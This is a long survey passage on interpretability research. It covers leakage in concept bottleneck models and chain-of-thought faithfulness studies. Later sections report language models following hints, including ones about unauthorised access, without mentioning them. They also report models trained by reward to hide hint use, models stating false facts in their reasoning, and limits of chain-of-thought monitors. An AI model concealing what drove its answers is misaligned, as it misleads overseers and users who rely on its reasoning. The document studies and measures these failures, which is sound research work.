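Researchers noticed the problem within a year of Koh and colleagues' work. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained X-ray models with only one concept each. Predicting the grade from a single concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models with a single concept score had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. A score named after one clinical sign therefore contained nearly all the information the model had about the grade.

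Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training, which lets the label shape the concept scores. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that leakage also happens without joint training. They removed every 4 and every 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained g to score "is a 4" and "is a 5" before any training on the label. The true answer to both was always no. A label predictor that received only these scores still distinguished odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, although the concepts themselves should have allowed only 50%.

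This happens because a score reflects how close an image comes to counting as a 4, which varies from digit to digit even when none of them is a 4. Sequential training leaves these differences in the scores, and f learns to use them. Independent training protects better against this, because training f on true yes-or-no answers gives it no such differences to learn from.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the label was "yes" if at least two of three quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two agree half the time, which settles the label. When they disagree, the label depends on the third quantity, and a model using only the named concepts has to guess, so its accuracy could average at most 75%. Joint models scored over 90% because the scores for both named concepts had become partial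 predictors of the third quantity.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image affects an output, to see where in the picture the scores came from. The map for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" didn't pick out the legs, whether training was joint or independent. They warn that the maps may be poorly suited to these models. But *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also found no match between bird concepts and distinct parts of the image under any training method.

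The annotations may be part of the cause. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up the bird data by majority vote, so if most crows in the photographs had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them. A model can then get "black wings" right by recognising a crow from its beak. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) fits this explanation. Some of its models used different parts of the image for different concepts, but on chest X-rays where every image in a class shared the same concepts, the models used much the same features for every concept.

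A model could decide strictly by a yes-or-no answer to "yellow legs" and still have got that answer from the bird's head. This fault is distinct from leakage into the label. *Show and Tell* (2025) describes a design that gives each concept a map of the image, so a person can correct the concept in one place. In its user study, people found that the highest-scoring images matched the name better for these concepts than for units of an ordinary network. That result is encouraging for the highest scores, but such a study would not detect a difference like that between 0.91 and 0.97.

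### Rounding to yes or no

One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches f. Both 0.91 and 0.97 become 1, which removes the gull-and-tern code. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. The model was highly accurate with unrounded scores, but rounding reduced its accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from unrelated concepts.

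In 2022, Marton Havasi and colleagues used rounding and let the prediction of each concept depend on the others, since concepts such as wing colour and tail colour tend to go together. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega measured what a model of this type loses. They deliberately used only some of the available concepts.

| Images | Accuracy with ordinary scores | Accuracy with rounded scores |
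|---|---|---|
| Animals | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| Birds | 77.6% | 75.5% |
| Animals and vehicles in tiny photographs | 73.8% | 68.9% |
| Artificial solids | 100.0% | 29.7% |

Rounding the concept scores reduces accuracy only a little when the concepts are informative. But the model had to sort the artificial solids into four shapes using concepts that carried almost no information about shape. Its perfect accuracy with ordinary scores therefore came almost entirely from leakage, and with rounded scores it did little better than chance.

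Havasi and colleagues also tried to recover accuracy with a side channel, an extra connection that carries unnamed information from the image to the label predictor. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), this made the models harder to interpret and correct. The side channel lets information bypass the named concepts, which the design was meant to prevent. Koh and colleagues had foreseen that if the side channel also carries information about a concept, a person can't fully correct that concept's effect on the label.

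Even yes-or-no answers can reveal more about an image than the concepts' names suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues made meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of digit images and recording which side each image fell on. One such answer predicted whether a digit was even with 55.8% accuracy, and a hundred together did so with 78.3% accuracy, or 92.4% when the answers were not rounded to yes or no. Enough answers will narrow down what an image shows, even if the individual questions are meaningless.

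Parisini and colleagues would not call this leakage, since the information is in the true answers and the model hasn't added any. I(y; c), the information that the true concepts give about the label, is larger than one would expect. But under either definition, a reader of a hundred yes-or-no concepts has the same problem, because the label may follow from a pattern across the answers that none of the concept names describes.

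### Putting a number on leakage

Accuracy couldn't distinguish the two models of coloured solids, so researchers needed another way to detect leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as the information that the scores give about the label to someone who already knows the true concepts:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

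For the gulls and terns, knowing that a bird has wings leaves one bit of uncertainty about its species. Knowing the score as well removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) had used nearly the same definition.

To estimate the quantity, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the scores. On artificial data where they controlled the leakage, the estimates mostly fell when they should. With small datasets, some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity, so a low estimate from little data is only weak evidence that leakage is low.

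Parisini and colleagues measure each concept separately, which can show a user which scores are risky to correct:

leakage of concept i = [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] ÷ H(y), or zero if this is negative

If each concept in the OR task is present half the time, independently of the other, then knowing whether concept one is really present removes 38% of the uncertainty about the label. If the concept's score completely determined the label, it would remove 100%, and the leakage would be the difference, 62%. A companion measure applies the same calculation to information about other concepts. Across eight datasets, the leakage measure had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy lost when the researchers replaced all the models' concept scores with true values.

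Parisini and colleagues treat that loss of performance after correction as a sure sign of leakage in ordinary concept bottleneck models, but a model that performs well after correction may still have leakage.

They also used their measures to find what causes leakage. Leakage increases when λ is low, when the label predictor is too simple to learn the real rule, or when the type of score can carry more information than a yes-or-no concept needs. Raising λ reduced leakage up to a point, after which leakage levelled off above zero and sometimes rose again. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

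Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of an incomplete list of concepts. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the aggressiveness score. A doctor who corrects that score would then unknowingly change the model's information about spread too. The researchers advise developers to check first how well the true concept values predict the label. They consider the task unsuited to this approach if even a complicated classifier does badly with those values and no more concepts are available.

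Almudévar and colleagues attribute the problem to training, which requires each score to contain all the information about its concept but allows it to contain other information too. Models even keep information that doesn't help predict the label. On the artificial solids, for example, the scores removed 21% of the uncertainty about which way the object was facing.

Their remedy adds a third term to the training error, which pulls the scores for a concept towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. Random noise blurs any small differences that remain. The gulls and terns would both move towards the same score. At its strongest setting, the remedy removed all measurable leakage from the artificial solids. On photographs of birds, some leakage remained. The scores still reduced uncertainty about attributes missing from the list by 2.4%, down from 3.8%,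 and accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%.

### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that uses only the listed concepts must discard useful information and will often be wrong, and people don't want inaccurate models, however readable they are. He accepts that leakage can do harm, and calls it *benign* when it meets two conditions. Let R be the part of the model's internal scores that holds unnamed information, and let C̄ᵢ be the part a person overwrites when correcting concept i. The subscript −i means "all the concepts except i".

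- *Sufficiency:* I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The unnamed part holds everything about the label that the image shows and the concepts leave out.
- *Localisation:* I(Y; C̄ᵢ | R, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The part that a person can overwrite adds as much about the label as the true concept would.

The gull-and-tern model fails because the same number holds both the concept and the code, so correcting the concept erases the code. Espinosa Zarlenga's main example is a model that keeps the two apart, identifying birds from 22 concept scores and 500 other, unnamed numbers. During training, he also penalised errors the model made after he set all 22 concepts to their true values.

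This leaky model identified 73.3% of birds correctly, and a comparison model without leakage identified 47.6%. The two detected the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model benefited more from corrections. They also used the concepts in similar ways. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights, compared with 4.5 for two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting points. Without the extra penalty, the overlap was only 2.0. He asks why we should call the comparison model interpretable but not the leaky one.

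The similarity is also evidence that the model often bypasses its named concepts. If both models detect the concepts equally well and give them similar weights, most of the 26-point difference in accuracy must come from the 500 unnamed numbers. Each may have a small weight, but together they determine the model's answer for many birds.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. The first point is fair, but the second confuses explaining what the bird is with explaining why the model gave its answer. If a model without leakage has no concept for tail shape and mistakes a tern for a gull, its concepts can't explain what makes the bird a tern. They do fully explain why the model answered "gull", because it based its answer on them alone. A leaky model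 makes better decisions, but its concepts explain them only in part.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

The case for benign leakage also depends on people being able to correct the model safely. Espinosa Zarlenga's extra penalty addresses the case where someone has corrected every concept. In practice, a doctor or birdwatcher will correct two or three concepts and leave the rest.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied those intermediate stages in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They prove that a model can meet the localisation condition exactly, and the sufficiency condition as closely as one likes, while true corrections still make its predictions arbitrarily worse.

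Correcting a concept score can fail because f learns to use the scores and the unnamed numbers in combination. For example, a model might often get "hooked beak" wrong in blurred photographs and have an unnamed number that registers blur. Then f can learn to reverse the beak score whenever the picture is blurred. If a person corrects the score but leaves the unnamed number unchanged, f reverses the corrected score.

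The proof shows only that such models can exist. To find out how common they are, the researchers also trained models to identify birds using 80 different sets of 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, the models did slightly better on average once all 50 concepts were correct. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than it had been before any corrections.

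Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any single correction that increases the error. This reduced the share of correction orders with a harmful stage to 51.4% and cut the worst harm during correction by 93% on average, so the remaining harm was mostly slight. The models' accuracy before any correction was about 78% whether they had both penalties, only the first, or neither, so it did not reflect these differences.

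Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that no property of the scores could guarantee safe correction, because the outcome also depends on how f uses them. The newer results make that caveat much more important, because leakage that does no harm once every concept is right can still mislead someone who fixes only the first few mistakes they notice. The harm was also greater when the concept list left out more of what mattered for the task, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga says leakage is needed.

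### Accurate, correctable and explained

Even if further training removed the harmful stages altogether, leaving a model that was accurate and safe to correct, its concepts might still not explain its decisions. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network and, during training, overwrote 22 of its internal numbers with the true concepts and penalised any errors that followed. He never trained those numbers to match the concepts, and they didn't form a bottleneck. People could still improve the finished network's answers by correcting it. This shows that the network responds sensibly to information a person puts in, but not that it was using the same information beforehand.

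Corrections can help for the wrong reason. In *concept embedding models*, each concept has two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. Parisini and colleagues found that after training with simulated corrections, the list for the true answer carried more information about the label than the list for the false one on two of five datasets. A person who picks the true answer therefore also gives the model extra information about the label. These models were also about as accurate at identifying birds when up to 90% of the concepts were missing from their training, so the rest of the model could replace most of what the named concepts contributed.

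Which of these properties matters depends on the use. A birdwatcher who wants the right species has good reason to prefer 73.3% accuracy to 47.6%. Someone checking whether the model relied on the beak or on the branch the bird was sitting on needs to know what information the unnamed numbers contributed.

Someone could test this in a model that keeps the unnamed numbers separate. They could take two photographs with nearly the same concept scores but different labels, swap only the unnamed numbers, and run f again. If the labels swap too, the unnamed numbers distinguished the two birds, not the displayed concepts. For a single photograph, they could replace the unnamed numbers with those from many other birds. If the label stays the same, the named concepts were enough to produce it, and the model's partial explanation is a good one for that bird.

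## Language models that use a hint and do not mention it

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, which can only report on the concepts in its list, a language model can write about anything in its prompt. Nothing in its design therefore stops its chain of thought from mentioning whatever affected the answer. To test whether it does, researchers use much the same method as Nisbett and Wilson did with people. They add something to the prompt that changes some of the answers, then check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

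### Counting the admissions

A typical hint experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep the cases where the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases admit that the hint had an influence.

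The result is an *admission rate*. If 40 answers switch and 10 chains of thought admit using the hint, the rate is 25%.

But some answers would have switched without a hint, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 difficult science questions twice without hints. The model got 52 wrong on the first attempt, then got 16 of those right on the second.

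Suppose researchers add hints giving the right answers to those 52 questions, and 40 answers switch. About 16 would have switched anyway, and in those cases there is no influence to admit. A fairer calculation is:

admission rate = admissions ÷ (switches with the hint − switches expected without it)

With 10 admissions, the corrected rate is 10 ÷ (40 − 16), or 42%, instead of 25%. The size of the correction depends on where the hint points, because a model that tries again is probably more likely to move to the right answer than to any particular wrong one. METR points out that a model may also have ruled out one or two options already and be guessing between the rest. In that case, chance switches don't fall evenly on all the options, although researchers sometimes assume they do.

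### From answer patterns to reasoning models

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential early version of the experiment, which Miles Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. Turpin's team rearranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

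The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* interprets this as evidence that the chain of thought isn't the only route from question to answer. None of the chains of thought mentioned the pattern, yet the answers depended on it, so the pattern seemed to have influenced the answers without passing through the chain of thought.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used six kinds of hint:

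- a professor or user suggests an answer;
- the model appears to have given that answer earlier in the conversation;
- a visual pattern marks the option;
- data attached to the question lists the answer;
- the prompt includes code that will supposedly grade the answer;
- a message announces that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1 in 39%. For the more worrying hints, such as those involving unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space.

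Chen and colleagues hoped that reinforcement learning, which here meant rewarding correct answers to difficult maths and coding problems, would raise the admission rate, because a model that relied more on its written reasoning might include more of what mattered in it. The rate at first rose by 63% of its starting value on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% and 20%, even with much more training.

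Anthropic also tried rewarding the model for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow them more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. In one example, the model was asked which of four things increases cancer risk and given a hint that the answer was fish. It wrote a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint. The reward depended only on the answer, so the model got no extra reward for an honest chain of thought.

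Other kinds of training can also change how openly a model follows hints. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested the language model OLMo-3 at four stages of its training. After training on example answers, it followed hints most often but was also most open about it. In its chain of thought, it often reached the right answer, noted the conflict with the hint and described giving in to the hint. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, it followed fewer hints but acknowledged a smaller share of them, and it tended to rework its argument until it reached the hinted answer. A final stage of reinforcement learning reduced hint-following again but did not make the model as open as before. The study covered only one family of models and 100 questions, but it shows that a model can become both harder to mislead and less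 open.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

Questions don't normally come with hints, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unexplained influences on models' answers to ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, then separately asked the same question with the two things swapped.

When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" 198 times out of 200. In one chain of thought, it gave the reason that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered "no" 126 times out of 200, although the correct answer is "yes". This time, the reason in the chain of thought was that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different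 continents.

The unusual interpretation of the question in the second argument can't be the rule the model generally follows, because the model compares the same two places without difficulty in the first argument. A reader who saw only the second argument might accept that interpretation.

The researchers made 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

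- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that whole group of questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The version it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

GPT-4o-mini failed on 13% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04% (two pairs).

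The last figure makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet look far more faithful than its 25% admission rate does, but that figure counts contradictions among all the pairs, including the great majority where the model showed no bias. The admission rate covers only cases where a hint had changed the answer. A model with few biases could therefore do very well on the contradiction measure and still never mention the biases it has.

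Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models settle on "yes" or "no" early and then produce reasons for it. Alternatively, the wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls, and the model then bases its answer on them. The researchers have some evidence against this second explanation. Probes could partly predict the bias from the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning, and models sometimes changed their facts between two versions of a question, for example by giving the same film two different release dates. At least one of those dates is wrong, so these chains of thought contain false statements as well as omissions.

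### Rates that depend on the judge

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, using Chen and colleagues' six kinds of hint. The rate at which models admitted using a hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Chen and colleagues' study.

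Much of that difference may come from how researchers decide what counts as an admission. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, judged the same 10,276 cases in three ways. The first was a search for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second also had three language models vote on the cases without such phrases. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

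| Cases | Phrases | Phrases and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Professor's suggestion, all models | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by another. The judges disagreed most about the professor hint. In 883 of 2,034 cases, the method that combined phrases with a panel detected an admission that the model had used the hint and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. The reverse happened twice.

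Suppose a model writes "the professor suggests C, but let me check" in its chain of thought, then argues for C on other grounds. The text mentions the hint but presents the answer as the result of independent checking. That is enough for a reader who only needs a warning that the hint was there, but it doesn't tell a reader why the model chose C, so the stricter judge is better for that purpose. Even a strict judge can assess only how the text presents the hint, and the evidence that the hint made a difference comes from the switch in the answer.

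Most people who use a reasoning model read its final answer but not the long thinking text before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the two parts separately for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer. The words appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, in both parts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the final answer in 0.5%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 final answers contained them.

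Young suggests in *Lie to Me* that models systematically suppress the admission in their answers. The word counts are weak evidence for this. Some of the search words, such as "source" and "pattern", could easily appear for other reasons in thinking text that runs to thousands of words. A final answer also leaves out most of the thinking that came before it. Showing suppression would require comparing how often answers omit a hint with how often they omit other considerations that mattered as much. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

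Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used hints closer to the information a model is given when it works as someone's assistant. In one task, about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the prompt revealed the user's political views, either in a summary or through raw material such as emails or browsing history. This information appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a software tool the model had supposedly called.

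Gema and colleagues counted an admission only when the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models they tested, many of them from 2026, made such admissions less often when the cue appeared in raw material than in a summary, and less often when it appeared in a tool result than in a message. Even with identical wording, the gap between messages and tool results was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points.

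Chance may explain part of this gap. Answers matched the user's side in only 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition, and a model that always took the same side would match about half the time. The researchers reduced this problem by using only cases where the model hadn't taken a firm position without the cue. But if information from a tool influences answers less, more of the matches in the tool cases will be coincidences, where there is no influence to mention.

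Some of the newer closed models also follow simple hints without mentioning them. Dhoot and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions each model could already answer. For each model, they took the share of questions on which it followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted the share on which it chose the same option without a hint. In the earlier example, this would be (30 − 16) ÷ 52, or 27 percentage points. For simple hints, the results ranged from 3 points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. However, companies often release only a summary of a closed model's chain of thought, and the summary could omit a hint that the full text mentions.

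### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues conclude from the earlier results that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain a model's decision. They say a faithful one must be sound, affect the conclusion and include all the relevant causes. A chain of thought that leaves out a hint the model used fails the last requirement. They also describe a model that works out a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, to calculate the perimeter without noting the mistake. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have done some of the calculation outside them.

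They are partly concerned about how people use chains of thought. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers involving chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret models, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems. They imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a fixed sign, then writes that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trust that statement would look for the wrong fault.

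Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test confuses unfaithful reports with incomplete ones. They tested three small language models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed the hint test in every setting. They then asked whether the failed ones had still helped to produce the answer. To find out, they combined questions and chains of thought from different runs:

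direct effect = P(hinted question, original chain) − P(original question, original chain)

indirect effect = P(original question, hinted chain) − P(original question, original chain)

Here P is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, and the "hinted chain" is one the model wrote after seeing the hint, without mentioning it. Suppose the hinted answer is C, and the model gives it a probability of 10% with the original question and chain. If swapping in the hinted chain raises that probability to 35%, the extra 25 points must come from the chain's text, because the question no longer includes the hint.

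With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clear for every model and task, and often about as large as the direct one. So the hint affected the answer partly through the text, even though the text never mentioned it. This complicates the usual reading of Turpin and colleagues' result, because chains of thought that all omit the hint can still differ in what they argue, and the hint may influence the answer through those arguments.

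Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They sampled several chains of thought for each question and found that Gemma 3 mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. They take the rise with more attempts as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness. But a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each attempt would be enough to produce that result, and a reader normally sees only one attempt. Extra attempts made little difference for the other two kinds of hint they tried. The later conference version also included reasoning models, and many of the failed chains again counted as faithful on other tests.

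METR replies that a safety team wants to catch models planning something dangerous, such as sabotage, and METR expects such plans to take several steps of reasoning. A model needs almost no reasoning to follow a professor's suggestion, so its failure to mention the suggestion is weak evidence about whether it could leave a complicated plan out of its chain of thought.

METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B maths problems that each model had failed in ten out of ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. METR added one of 131 clues, which ranged from the plain answer to small puzzles, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. It also measured whether the model could solve each clue without writing anything down. The models often ignored the clues, so METR firmly told the models to use them.

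METR judged the results by two standards. *Strict* faithfulness requires the chain of thought to acknowledge the clue. *Relaxed* faithfulness also accepts a chain of thought that shows every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". A chain of thought that gives a dream as the source of 8 × 2, and then adds 7 to reach 23, meets only the relaxed standard. One that attributes 23 to divine inspiration meets neither.

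METR found only three plausible failures of the relaxed standard among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't solve without writing. By the strict standard, the models weren't reliably faithful even on difficult clues. So the text nearly always included the calculations, but not always their source.

METR then had another language model, o3, read each problem and chain of thought without seeing the clue, and decide whether the first model had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. When the clue was so simple that the first model could solve it without writing anything, o3 still identified about 99% of the runs that used it. A chain of thought can reveal that a model used a clue without mentioning it, just as a teacher may suspect copying when a pupil's working doesn't lead to the answer.

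These detection rates may be hard to match elsewhere. The models that used clues were working on problems they couldn't solve, and the others were working on problems they could sometimes solve, so o3 may partly have been recognising failed attempts. False alarms also matter more when the behaviour is rare. If 10 runs in 10,000 used a clue, a detector with these error rates would catch nearly all 10 and wrongly flag about 380 others.

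Dhoot and colleagues' results support METR's distinction between simple and complicated hints. When a hint required calculation, most of their 11 models silently followed it little more often than expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed such hints often, but nearly always said so. The researchers can't tell whether the other models were unable to work out the hints or were less inclined to follow them.

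But many important influences are simple. METR itself expects that a model could take a job applicant's protected characteristics into account without showing it in its chain of thought. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, seldom mentioned an applicant's religion when it changed the model's loan decisions. So although METR's findings are good news for someone watching for elaborate sabotage, they offer little to a rejected loan applicant.

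### What an omission proves

When a hint changes an answer and the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the report is incomplete because it leaves out a cause. Other parts of the report may still be true, and Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete chain of thought can still give enough insight for a particular task.

In the cancer question, the chain of thought might say that fish can contain pollutants, that some pollutants cause cancer, and that the answer is therefore fish. The first two statements could be true, but "therefore" also implies that this argument led the model to its answer. That claim is false if the model would have answered "fish" whatever it had written. If the hint led the model to write the argument, and the argument then made "fish" more likely, the claim is partly true, but the reader still doesn't know why the model argued for fish. Unlike an admission rate,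 Zaman and Srivastava's method of swapping chains can help distinguish these two cases.

Other statements are false regardless of what the report omits. The model that wrote about a dream had no dream, and a film has only one original release date. A chain of thought can also mention a hint and still be wrong about its effect, for example by crediting the professor's hint for an answer the model would have given anyway.

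The admission rate is more useful for deciding what to infer when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint's influence. Suppose a hint affects 300 of a model's 1,000 answers, and the chain of thought never reports an influence that wasn't there. With an admission rate of 25%, the chain of thought reports the influence for 75 of the affected answers and omits it for 225. Adding the 700 unaffected answers gives 925 with no reported influence. The lack of a report therefore lowers the probability that the hint affected an answer only from 30% to 24%. With an admission rate of 90%, it would lower the probability to 4%.

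To make that calculation, the reader needs the admission rate for the same model and the same kind of influence, because rates vary widely with both. No rate exists for an influence that nobody has thought to test.

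## Language models that write out their work on hard problems

METR found that when models used a clue they couldn't work out without writing, their chains of thought nearly always included the calculations. A general reason to expect this is that, on a long enough problem, a language model can't reach the answer without using what it has written. The text is therefore part of the process that produces the answer as well as a report on that process.

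### Why long calculations need written steps

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the design of the *Transformer*, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer is a stack of layers. Every token passes up the stack, and each layer can use what the layers below it calculated about that token and earlier ones. At the top, the network chooses the next token. Information can move up the stack and forward through the text, but it can get from a high layer back to a low one only if the network writes it as a token, which then enters at the bottom.

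Suppose each of a thousand numbered boxes contains the number of another box. Someone gives a language model a starting box and asks which box it reaches after 200 moves, moving each time to the box whose number is inside the current one. If the model has 60 layers and each layer can make one move, it runs out of layers after 60 moves. If it writes down the number of the box it has reached, it can start again from there. It has to write three box numbers, after 60, 120 and 180 moves, before it can give the answer. If someone changes the second number, the model will carry on from the wrong box.

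The extra tokens in a longer question let the network do more work in parallel, but its depth still limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be. Real networks don't assign one step to each layer, so counting the layers doesn't give the exact limit.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that current models have the *externalised reasoning property*, meaning that for sufficiently difficult tasks, Transformers must use their chain of thought as working memory, and people can by default understand it. Transformers need this working memory because of their design, but whether people can understand it depends on training, because nothing in the design stops a model from giving words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be readable because models first learn from huge amounts of human writing and tend to keep using words as people do.

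Even a readable chain of thought can leave out a simple influence, such as a hint. The three box numbers show how the model got from the first box to the last, but not why it started at the first box.

Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the *necessity* of writing from the *propensity* to write. A person has to use paper for a long sum but may think aloud about lunch only from habit. When a model writes only from habit, the serial argument doesn't guarantee that it used the text to reach its decision.

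### Cutting the text short

The argument doesn't say which problems are long enough for a given model, so researchers have to find out by experiment. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used three tests that later work has built on:

- *Truncation:* cut off the chain of thought partway and make the model answer. If it gives the same answer as it did with the full text, it didn't need the rest.
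- *Errors:* put a mistake into one step and let the model continue. If the answer doesn't change, the model may not be using that step.
- *Filler:* replace the text with meaningless tokens. If the model does just as well, it benefits at most from the extra processing and not from the words.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) note in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that tests of this kind suggested that chains of thought may not be faithful, especially those of larger models. This would follow from the serial argument if larger models can do more of the work before they write anything.

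Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, applied truncation to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each chain of thought, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

1. They interrupted the model and made it answer immediately.
2. They used a probe to read the answer from the model's internal activity.
3. They gave the text so far to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which answer the text had reached, if any.

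If the first two methods succeed well before the third, the model has settled on an answer that its text hasn't yet revealed.

This happened often on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall. Interrupting the model or probing it gave accurate predictions from the start, while the reader of the text could predict accurately only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began much closer to chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the reader improved as the text went on. A difference of zero means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, the contrast was much weaker, at 0.435 and 0.227.

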